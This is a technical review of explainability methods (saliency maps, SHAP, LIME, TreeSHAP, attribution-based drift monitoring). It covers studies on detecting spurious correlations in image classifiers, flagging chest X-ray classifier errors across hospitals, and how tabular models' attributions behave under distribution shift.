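To draw a mask, an expert must know where the evidence should be. A developer inspecting a finished network usually has a harder problem, because the fault could be anything. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults to see whether maps would expose them. They used hand X-rays (where the task was to estimate the age group), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

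To check that a network had picked up the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for any signal and class. They then compared maps by SSIM. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
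| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty against normal network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty against normal network, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The high values in the first row mean the maps do mark the tag, so they can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. With the blurred background, all the methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

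The middle row represents a developer who has no tagged images and doesn't know that the tag matters. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a developer no usable warning. But they classify an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the faulty network's maps did look different. The comparison lacks a baseline SSIM between maps from two normal networks that differ only in their random seed. If that is also about 0.37, the difference doesn't indicate a fault.

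The last row concerns false alarms. If a normal network's maps of tagged images resemble a faulty network's, someone reading them may infer a fault that isn't there. The normal network's maps also had an SSIM of 0.46 to 0.61 with a map of the tag alone, though some of this similarity may come from blank areas. A network that passes the 10% test may still respond slightly to the tag without changing its prediction, so a map that marks the tag may be partly right.

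The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the faulty classifier, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Telling participants about possible spurious signals changed neither median. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier, much as in the earlier study with 54 people. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had been told about the signals and used TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept chosen by the user.

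Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, supply the missing comparison between random seeds. They trained 100 networks with a planted fault and 100 without, each from different starting weights, to classify simple drawn shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30. Guessing would be right half the time. These are its accuracies on images without the planted artefact:

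| Planted artefact | Images of the affected class | Images of other classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small square | 84% | 59% |
| Stripe | 90% | 69% |
| Noise over the whole image | 86% | 61% |

So even maps of clean images contain a lot of information about a hidden fault, including one with no particular location. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see this information. Their classifier had examples from 140 networks, half of which had exactly that fault. A developer typically has one network and no list of its faults, so this method isn't yet a practical way to find them.

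### Predictions about inputs far from the data

A more general objection is that a saliency map describes only one input. It shows which parts of that input the output depends on, which tells you little about very different inputs. You could also learn much the same thing by looking at what the network's mistakes on a test set have in common. On this view, maps can't support predictions about behaviour far from the data, and someone moving a classifier to another hospital needs those predictions.

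The best reply is that maps can reveal differences between models that no ordinary test set would show. In the lender example, interventional SHAP values differ between income models that give the same output for every ordinary applicant, and they indicate how those outputs will diverge once the two incomes differ. In the experiment with drawn shapes, maps of clean images likewise showed how a neural network would respond to an artefact that was absent from those images.

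With a neural network, a map gives you at most a hypothesis, which you have to test on altered inputs. For example, if the map highlights the side marker on an X-ray, you can paste that marker onto other X-rays and see whether the predictions change. The map is useful because it helps you choose which of many possible tests to run.

This reply works for maps that look odd, but it is much weaker for maps that look right. A plausible map gives no hint of what to test, and the new hospital may differ in a way that none of the inspected X-rays showed. So I think the objection mostly holds against using plausible maps as reassurance, but mostly fails against using odd maps as warnings.

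### A test at hospitals in the United States and Vietnam

Saliency maps could be poor evidence about a whole network and still help identify its individual mistakes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in November 2026, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients and on external data from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi.

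| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Source of the labels | Radiology reports | Consensus of 3 or 5 radiologists | Consensus of 5 radiologists |
| Decisions per network | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| Flags, DenseNet-121 | 19,862 | 480 | 1,160 |
| Share of those flags that were correct | 36% | 53% | 43% |

A decision is one X-ray checked for one finding, such as an enlarged heart, and a flag is a decision that the finding is present. Each network made 303,768 decisions, but most concern NIH patients, and most are about findings the network didn't flag. The evidence on wrong flags at new hospitals therefore comes from only 1,640 flags by DenseNet-121 and 2,181 by ViT-B/16, which is still a decent number.

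To score a map without knowing the correct label, Chapagai and colleagues define its anatomical enrichment. A segmentation program outlines the lungs and heart, and a slightly enlarged area around them is the chest region $R$. If $M_u$ is the positive attribution of pixel $u$ and $\Omega$ is the whole image, then

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} M_u \,\big/\, \sum_{u \in \Omega} M_u}{|R| \,/\, |\Omega|}$$

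$E$ is the share of the attribution inside the chest region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers. A map that spreads attribution evenly across the image has $E = 1$. If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5.

Dividing by the size of the region only partly corrects for framing. A map that lies entirely inside the chest gets $E = 1/0.6 = 1.67$ if the chest covers 60% of the image, but 1.43 if it covers 70%. Two hospitals that frame the chest differently can therefore have different values even when every map is equally well placed.

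The team set three hypotheses in advance:

1. Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong ones.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

### Results for location and concentration

The maps often missed the findings. Radiologists marked one point for each of 520 findings at Stanford, and 88.8% of their points fell inside the reference outline. For the same findings, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Results also varied greatly by finding. DenseNet-121's peak fell inside the outline in 96% of cases for enlarged hearts at the NIH and 5% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi. Size probably explains part of this difference, since a heart is a much bigger target.

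Maps also changed between hospitals, but in no consistent direction. For DenseNet-121, the median enrichment over all flags barely changed. When each finding was considered separately, it fell for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose significantly for none. At Stanford, it fell by 0.23 for enlarged hearts and 0.19 for collapsed lungs, about as much as the change in framing from 60% to 70% could produce. For ViT-B/16, the overall median rose by 0.20 at Stanford, and in Hanoi enrichment fell for four findings and rose for two. The first hypothesis therefore held for DenseNet-121 within individual findings, but failed for ViT-B/16.

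A shift like this may still be useful for monitoring a patient population, but it doesn't show whether the decisions have become less reliable.

### Results for error detection

For the second hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues used the AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones. For the third, they fitted a logistic model on half of the NIH test patients:

$$s = \sigma\big(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \hat{m} + \gamma_2 \hat{g} + \gamma_3 \hat{E}\big)$$

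Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\hat{m}$ is the distance between the network's output and its threshold for a flag, $\hat{g}$ is the change in output when one mirrors the X-ray, and $\hat{E}$ is the enrichment, all on standardised scales. They compared this with the same model without $\hat{E}$. The table gives the results for flags with Grad-CAM:

| Network and site | AUC of enrichment alone | Change in AUC from adding enrichment |
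| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to chance everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Distance from the threshold did better, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.69, and adding enrichment to it never helped meaningfully. The paper's headline figure of 0.011 is an upper limit that allows for sampling error. The largest gain measured for flags was 0.005.

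A reader could gain little from rejecting maps that miss the chest. At every site, fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1. In Hanoi, that is at most 34 flags, so even if all of them were wrong, rejecting them would catch only about 5% of the 656 wrong flags there.

Confidence was a modest guide to whether a flag was correct, but a more useful one than enrichment. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's flags lowered the share that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

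By contrast, DenseNet-121's maps were more concentrated on the chest when it missed a finding than when it correctly reported nothing. The missed cases probably contained real evidence that fell just short of the threshold. With a model refitted on labelled X-rays from the new site, enrichment raised the AUC for detecting misses by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi. This gain came from treating more concentrated maps as a sign of higher error risk, which is the opposite of the safeguard argument.

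### The class activation map and the class score

For networks like DenseNet-121, there is an exact relation between the map and the decision. The last layers average each feature map $F^k_{uv}$ over its $Z$ positions and then take a weighted sum, with weights $\theta_k$ and a bias $b_c$ for class $c$:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \theta_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} F^k_{uv}$$

The class activation map applies the same weights at each position, without averaging first:

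$$C_{uv} = \sum_k \theta_k F^k_{uv}$$

Swapping the order of the two sums in the class score gives

$$\sum_{u,v} C_{uv} = Z\,(S_c - b_c)$$

so the map adds up to the class score minus its bias, times a constant. The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to $F^k_{uv}$ is $\theta_k / Z$ at every position, so Grad-CAM's weights are also $\theta_k / Z$. The Grad-CAM map of such a network is therefore just the positive part of $C_{uv}$, divided by $Z$.

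The map splits up the same evidence that the score adds together, so it can't independently check the decision, and a confident mistake must also have a map with a large total. If a network mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for pneumonia, the map will mark that shadow and look much like the map of a real case.

The identity doesn't determine where the evidence lies. Suppose a map has four cells, the first two of which cover the chest. The values $(8, 2, -1, -1)$, $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ and $(-1, -1, 2, 8)$ each add up to 8, so all three maps give the same score. After Grad-CAM drops the negative values, their enrichments are 2, 1 and 0. Enrichment could therefore have provided information that confidence didn't, and the two were almost uncorrelated among flags. But enrichment contained very little information about which flags were wrong.

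The identity also doesn't guarantee that the pixels under a bright cell supplied the evidence, because in a deep network a single cell of the last layer can depend on pixels far outside its own square.

ViT-B/16 has no such averaging step, so the identity doesn't apply to it. Enrichment was still a poor indicator of wrong flags at all three sites, with LIME and SHAP as well as Grad-CAM.

### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

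In the error detector fitted at the NIH, enrichment had a weight of −0.071 for DenseNet-121, so a flag with a more concentrated map counted as slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right, and the weight after refitting was +0.348. The NIH detector therefore performed worse in Hanoi with enrichment than without it.

"Reversed" slightly overstates this, because the relation at the NIH was so weak that enrichment alone was not clearly different from chance. But the change between the hospitals is probably real. LIME enrichment rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP enrichment rose from 0.454 to 0.556.

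Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the change comes from the mix of findings. Suppose a network flags an enlarged heart 100 times, always with an enrichment of 1.8, and pneumonia 100 times, always with 1.4. Within each finding, enrichment is the same for correct and wrong flags, so it can't separate them. If 60 of the heart flags and 40 of the pneumonia flags are correct, the AUC of enrichment over all flags is 0.60. At a hospital where 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the pneumonia flags are correct, the AUC is 0.40, so higher enrichment now goes with wrong flags even though the maps are unchanged.

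The data fit this account fairly well. Within single findings, the median AUC for DenseNet-121 was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, a far smaller gap than that between 0.484 and 0.618. Labels may also contribute, because the NIH labels come from reports and miss some real findings. Some of the flags counted as wrong there are therefore probably right, and so are their maps. The Hanoi X-rays also all had the same beam direction, while almost two in five NIH test X-rays had the opposite one.

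A hospital can't know the mix of findings and errors in advance. Even with local labels, adding enrichment did not reliably improve the detection of wrong flags.

### Limits of the cross-hospital study

The biggest limit is that a map that marks the wrong lung can have the same enrichment as one that marks the disease, because nearly all of the area that radiologists outlined lies inside the chest region. A radiologist would notice that difference, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test any readers. Their results are therefore good evidence against automatically checking whether a map is on the chest, but weaker evidence against using maps to help an expert. They do cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations failed to offset the harm done by a biased model. They also note that other summaries of a map, such as the disagreement between attribution methods, might work better.

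SHAP used 50 NIH X-rays as background data at every site, so in Hanoi part of each attribution may reflect the difference between the hospitals' scanners. The team didn't use attribution methods designed for transformers. Some findings were also rare, with only ten lung lesions at Stanford. The team added the refitted models and the within-finding analyses after the planned analyses, so the explanation of the reversal is more tentative than the conclusion that enrichment doesn't help.

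Chapagai and colleagues compare their results with those of *Beyond Accuracy* (Mamun and colleagues, 2026), which studied anatomy-guided X-ray classifiers under domain shift. On external data, the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable, while calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, got worse. This is another case where the maps looked plausible while the decisions became less reliable. But these results are averages over groups of patients, so they don't show whether the maps of individual mistakes looked normal.

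Chapagai and colleagues recommend using the scarce labelled X-rays from a new hospital to adjust thresholds and confidence scores. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 with its NIH threshold found only one of 121 cases of fluid in the lungs, even though it still ranked such cases well above others (AUC 0.83). A map beside every flag would not have helped the other 120 patients, because the network did not flag them.

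## Attributions for tabular models under drift

Many models that score loans, payments or patients use tabular data, and many of these are ensembles of decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which covers the TreeSHAP method, found gradient boosted trees more accurate than neural networks and linear models on all three of its medical datasets. Trees respond to unfamiliar values differently from neural networks. Tabular data can also drift in ways specific to tables, for example when two columns stop being correlated or a new category appears.

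### Values beyond the training range

Suppose that 60% of the applicants in a lender's training data earn 30 thousand and 40% earn 60 thousand, with correct risk scores of 0.3 and 0.1. A tree with one split fits these data perfectly:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if } x \le 45 \\ 0.1 & \text{if } x > 45 \end{cases}$$

So do two small ReLU networks:

$$g(x) = 0.3 - 0.01\max(0, x - 40), \qquad h(x) = g(x) + 0.01\max(0, x - 60)$$

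All three models have an average output of 0.22 on the training data. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus this average:

| Income (thousands) | Tree $f$ | Network $g$ | Network $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 60 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 100 | −0.12 | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| 600 | −0.12 | −5.52 | −0.12 |

For incomes above 45, the tree's SHAP value stays constant, even if someone has entered the income in cents. The attribution is faithful because the output is constant too, but it doesn't show that the income is absurd. An ensemble behaves the same way beyond the outermost threshold of its trees.

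The networks differ only in a unit that outputs zero for every training applicant, so the data don't determine whether a network's attribution should level off or keep growing. Network $g$ gives a nonsensical risk score at 600, but its attribution also looks nonsensical, which makes the error easier to notice.

Inside the training range, trees can be the more erratic of the two. The tree assigns an attribution of +0.08 to an income of 44 and −0.12 to an income of 46. Mild inflation can therefore change many attributions if it moves people across a threshold, while a much larger change beyond the last threshold leaves attributions the same.

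Some newer tabular models' predictions don't go flat beyond the training range. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes trees with linear pieces instead of constant ones, whose attributions can grow like those of $g$. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5, a neural network trained on synthetic tables to make predictions on new ones. The model followed the trend beyond the training range but rarely gave the exact answer.

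### Columns that stop moving together

When two columns carry the same information, as the lender's declared and confirmed incomes did, an explanation can name the wrong one without anybody noticing. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give the example of a model that answers yes if $x_2 \ge 0$, and an explanation which holds that it answers yes if $x_1 \ge 0$. If both columns are normally distributed around zero with correlation $r$, the explanation predicts the model's answer with probability

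$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The explanation's predictions agree with the model's 100% of the time when the correlation between the two columns is 1, 86% at 0.9, 67% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. The explanation named the wrong column from the start, but the error became visible only after the shift. A test of predictive agreement on the original data would have given it a perfect score.

Real tables contain a lot of such redundancy. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) trained boosted trees on synthetic card payments. The columns included the payment amount, the cardholder's average over the past seven days and the ratio of the two. Average precision was 0.930 with all columns, 0.907 without the raw amount, 0.874 without the seven-day average and the ratio, and 0.336 without any of the three. A low attribution score for the raw amount therefore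 wouldn't mean that the payment amount is unimportant. And if a software fault corrupted the seven-day average, a model that had learned to rely on it would make errors even though the raw amounts were correct.

Relations between columns also depend on how people record the data. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues moved intensive-care models between a hospital in Dresden and a US database (*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, 2026). Some features had the same physiological meaning at both sites, while others reflected how each site collects its data. Simple and moderately complex models transferred significantly better than complex ones.

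### Categories absent from the training data

How a model treats a new category depends on how the software turns categories into numbers. Suppose a lender has one yes-or-no column each for employed, self-employed and retired applicants, and someone applies as a platform worker. Software that ignores unknown categories sets all three columns to zero. A tree that splits on "employed" then sends this applicant down the same branch as a retired person, and the attribution lists "not employed" as a factor against them. This correctly describes the model, but the applicant would probably read it as a judgement about platform work, which the model has no column for.

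Wu used another common encoding for columns with many categories, replacing each category with its frequency in the training data. If the software gives a new category a frequency of zero, the model treats it as extremely rare, even if half of this month's customers belong to it.

A column can also exist during training without ever being used. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, in which each column records whether an app contains a certain permission, function call or similar item. The list of columns comes from all the years, so a detector trained only on the first two years may have columns that were always zero in its training data.

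A tree can't split on such a column, so its SHAP value stays at zero however common the item becomes. In a neural network, the column's first-layer weights keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them, so the attribution for the first app with the new item depends partly on those random values. Both attributions are faithful to their models, but neither is evidence of whether the item is a sign of malware.

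### TreeSHAP on noisy and pandemic-year data

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested how the feature rankings of fixed tree models respond to drift. They trained random forests and XGBoost, a type of boosted trees, on five datasets, including a US survey of consumer spending and records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They then altered every row of the test data, either by adding normally distributed noise or by rescaling the features by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifting them up or down. They also tested one real shift by training on the spending survey from 2017 to 2019 and testing on the pandemic year 2020.

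For each test set, they ranked the features by the average size of their TreeSHAP values. These are some of the results:

| Data and shift | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Top five features kept | Kept at the same rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending, year 2020 | Random forest | 0.859 | 0.845 | 5 | 5 |
| Spending, year 2020 | XGBoost | 0.856 | 0.829 | 4 | 2 |
| Spending, rescaled | XGBoost | 0.854 | 0.795 | 5 | 5 |
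| Synthetic, noise | Random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 | 5 |
| COMPAS, rescaled | Random forest | 0.708 | 0.707 | 5 | 3 |
| Crime rates, rescaled | XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.814 | 4 | 1 |

The ranking is a poor guide to accuracy in both directions. On the synthetic data, the random forest lost ten points of AUC while its top five stayed in the same order. On COMPAS, two of the top five changed rank while the AUC hardly moved. (Two figures elsewhere in the results can't be right: a third of five features keeping their rank, and an overlap of 55.56% between two sets of five.)

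Zafar and colleagues call this stability misleading and attribute it to local methods perturbing the data around each input and fitting a simple model there. That describes LIME better than TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from the trees themselves. A more likely reason is that the sizes of the attributions are averaged. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $x > 0$ and −1 otherwise, these predictions are always correct, and $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every SHAP value is 1 or −1. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to $x$, a quarter of the inputs end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Accuracy falls to 75% and a quarter of the attributions change sign, but their average size is still 1.

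The stable ranking is also correct, in the sense that a fixed model that relied on a feature before the noise was added still relies on it afterwards. The noise has made the feature less informative about the correct label, but SHAP doesn't measure that change.

Averaging sizes hides another of their results. When they added strong noise to the age and race columns of COMPAS, the random forest's false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five TreeSHAP features before or after, so an auditor who looked only at the top five would have missed the change. But accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, so the model must also have missed fewer actual reoffenders, and its risk scores had probably risen across the board. SHAP values add up to the output minus a constant, so their signed average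 must then have risen too. An auditor could have found this in the same TreeSHAP values by keeping the signs. (Whether the harm was disproportionate depends on the measure. The gap between the groups grew by 6.5 points, but the rate roughly doubled for the protected group and more than tripled for the privileged one.)

### Rankings from month to month

Studies that follow feature importance over time give very different impressions. In the credit-risk model of *CredWise* (2026), the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.996, although the inputs had drifted. The paper measures drift with the population stability index, which compares the share $p_b$ of old values in each bin $b$ with the share $q_b$ of new ones:

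$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b) \ln \frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

The most drifted feature had an index of 0.33, about what a column split evenly between two bins would have if the split moved to 77% and 23%. But the index compares 2018 with the training period, while the correlation compares 2018 with 2017, so the ranking may have changed before 2017.

At the other extreme, Haque and colleagues compared the 100 most important features in consecutive months and found Jaccard distances (one minus the IoU) of about 0.9, so only about 18 of the 100 features were the same. They describe this as significant variability in the features the model uses. Two random selections of 100 from their 4,561 features would share about two. However, each month's ranking came from 100 apps and a sampling version of SHAP, so some of the turnover is surely chance. Ranking two separate samples of apps from the same month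 would show how much.

The choice of measure also affects how stable attributions appear. In John's credit-scoring study, importance vectors from different years had a cosine similarity of at least 0.991, but the Kendall correlation between their rankings was as low as 0.758. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the few features with the largest importance scores, while Kendall's correlation counts every swap in rank equally, even between features that barely matter.

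John's yearly retraining mixes changes in the data with changes in the model. Wu separates the two by running the same audit twice, with a fixed model and with one retrained every month. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the importance vectors of consecutive months, where 0 means identical, and the lowest Kendall correlation with the first month:

| Transactions | Fixed model: distance | Fixed model: lowest correlation | Retrained: distance | Retrained: lowest correlation |
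| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.037 | 0.71 |
| Fraudulent | 0.057 | 0.82 | 0.074 | 0.68 |

Across all transactions, retraining changed the ranking much more than drift did. Wu also concludes that explanations of fraud can change while explanations overall look stable. This matters in practice because analysts mostly look at suspected fraud.

Part of that contrast comes from sample size. Wu used 2,000 transactions a month for the first row, but the data contain only 258 to 592 frauds a month. With 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 transactions, the distance in the first row was 0.017, 0.012 and 0.009, so it shrinks as the sample grows, roughly as random error does. Extrapolating to 400 transactions gives about 0.027, nearly half the distance for fraud. The difference is probably real but closer to twofold than fivefold. Shuffling the frauds between months and repeating the comparison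 would show how much of it is due to chance.

### Payment fraud and an isolation forest

A ranking can stay similar and still become less faithful, so Ozechi tested both similarity and faithfulness on the fraud data whose inputs drifted without detectable concept drift. The model is an isolation forest. Each tree splits the data at random until a transaction is alone, and unusual transactions tend to need fewer splits. The model does not use the fraud labels.

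The attributions come from ExIFFI, a method that follows a transaction down each tree. A split that takes it from a group of 100 training transactions to a group of 5 earns the splitting feature $100/5 = 20$ points. The method adds up the points over all trees and scales them to a total of 1. To test faithfulness, Ozechi replaced a transaction's five highest-ranked features with their medians from the training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score $s$:

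$$\frac{|s(x') - s(x)|}{|s(x)|}$$

The test passes a basic check. Replacing only the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, and with 20 features the ratio was still 12.2.

Between consecutive windows, the feature rankings of the static model, trained only on the early period, had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83. Its fidelity score fell from 0.0349 in the first window to 0.0317 in the last, or by 9.1%. Ozechi concludes that explanation fidelity degrades under drift even though the ranking is largely preserved. But he also trained a separate forest on each window, and the results for those make this reading doubtful:

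| Trained on | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early period | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 |

All five forests score highest on window 1, so something about the later transactions seems to lower the score for any model. Distance from the training data does not seem to be the cause, because the forest trained on window 4 scores lowest on that window, 5.6% below its score on window 1. The forest trained on window 2 also scores lowest on its own data.

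If the static model loses as much when the data move away from its training data as the forest trained on window 4 gains when they move towards its own, the transactions themselves account for about 7 of the 9 percentage points, and distance from the training data accounts for about 2. With a single forest per window and no repeats, even those 2 points could be chance.

One possible explanation is that the evidence became spread over more features. In the static model, the top five features held 18% of the total attribution in the first window and 17% in the last, so replacing five features would remove slightly less of the evidence even if the ranking were as good as before. This could explain perhaps half of the 9.1%, but that estimate is very approximate because the shares are rounded. A better test would be to compare against a random ranking in every window, or to replace enough features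 to cover a fixed share of the attribution.

Ozechi then tested whether old explanations still apply after a model is updated. He retrained the forest at each window on all the data so far, and replaced the features that the static model's explanation ranked highest. This affected the updated model 72% to 77% as much as replacing its own top five features, and about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing random features. The old explanation was therefore still informative, but clearly less so than a fresh one.

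It is less clear that drift caused the loss. The gap was present at the first update and didn't grow as the data drifted further. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so two forests trained on the same data would also have somewhat different explanations, as *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found for deep models. The experiment lacks a comparison with a second static forest that uses a new random seed. If that forest's explanations also had only about 75% of the effect of fresh ones, drift would have contributed nothing.

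The scores for the updated forests' own explanations didn't decline either, rising from 0.036 at the first window to 0.041 at the last. Ozechi's advice to regenerate explanations after every update still holds, because each update changes the model being explained.

### Neural networks on records from other places and years

There is little evidence on how real shifts in tabular data affect attributions for neural networks. Neither of the two closest studies computes new attributions for a fixed network on the shifted data and tests their faithfulness.

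Lakkaraju and colleagues kept the network fixed but reused old explanations. They trained a five-layer network on records of one group of people, and explained it with a small set of LIME or SHAP explanations, each a linear model around a typical person. For anyone else, they used the explanation of the most similar typical person and checked whether it predicted the network's decision. These are the shares of correct predictions for the original group and for a group from another place:

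| Records | LIME: original | LIME: new | SHAP: original | SHAP: new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bail, two US states | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Schools, two districts | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Health, two Californian counties | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The relative falls are between 12% and 19%. A third method, which relies entirely on the training data and doesn't perturb it, fell by between 21% and 23%. This is decent evidence that a summary of a network made in one state doesn't carry over well to another. It is weaker evidence about attributions computed afresh for each defendant. Some of the fall could be because people in the new state are less similar to the typical people from the old one. A rule that always predicts the more common decision might also do better in one state than in the other.

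Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, did compute fresh attributions, but for retrained networks. Their networks predict from 18 health and economic indicators whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. They trained one on data from before 2012 and another on all years, from the same starting weights, and compared the attributions of the two for the same test inputs. The table shows the average share of top features that both networks had in common with the same sign, and how often the entire set matched:

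| Method | Top 3: shared | Top 3: all match | Top 5: shared | Top 5: all match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Random features with random signs would share 0.08 of the top three, so the networks agree far more than they would by chance. Still, a list of the five main reasons from the old network would almost never match the list from the new one, except with SmoothGrad. This matters for people who act on explanations, such as a rejected applicant who spends a year raising their income and then finds that the updated model gives more weight to their credit score.

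Some of these changes are probably appropriate, because the network changed too, and some of the changes in LIME and SHAP may come from random sampling. SmoothGrad may be stable only because its copies of the input are so noisy that every country gets nearly the same attributions. Comparing the attributions of different inputs within one network would test this, and *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* uses that comparison as its baseline. If two unrelated countries also shared 94% of their top features, the figure for SmoothGrad would be weak evidence that its attributions withstand retraining.

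## Changes in attributions as a sign of distribution shift

A lender often learns that a loan was a mistake only years later, when the borrower stops paying, but the attributions are available as soon as the model scores the application. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes using them to monitor models before the correct labels are known. Monitoring tools from Amazon and Google already track attributions and treat a change as a possible sign of worse performance, according to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024).

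The case for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A shift that harms a model changes how the model uses its features.
2. Attributions register that change.
3. So a change in the distribution of attributions warns of harm, and nobody needs labels to compute it.

The first premise is loosely worded, because a fixed model computes the same function before and after a shift. But the shift can change which parts of that function matter. In a decision tree, for example, new applicants may end up in branches that few earlier applicants reached.

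### The Explanation Shift detector

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, turn the idea into a test for tabular models:

1. Train a model $f$ on the original data, keeping some of those data aside.
2. Compute SHAP values $E(f, x)$ for the held-out data and for the new data.
3. Mark each held-out input with $a_x = 0$ and each new one with $a_x = 1$.
4. On half of the inputs, train a second classifier $g$ to predict $a_x$ from the SHAP values alone, by minimising $\sum_x \ell\big(g(E(f, x)), a_x\big)$ for a classification loss $\ell$.
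5. Measure the AUC of $g$ on the other half. An AUC near 0.5 means that $g$ can't tell old attributions from new ones, and a higher AUC raises the alarm.

If $g$ is a logistic regression, its coefficients also show which features' attributions have changed. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. The AUC of $g$ was lowest for California and highest for Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most. The result also depends on the model being monitored. For a model that predicts long commutes, the AUC was higher for Kansas than for Puerto Rico.

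They compared the detector with tests on inputs and predictions in two experiments. In one, they gradually increased the correlation between two columns of artificial data. In the other, they added more and more people from an ethnic group absent from the training data of an income model. The table shows how closely each test's score followed the size of the shift, as a correlation:

| Test | Artificial data | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
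| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier on SHAP values | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
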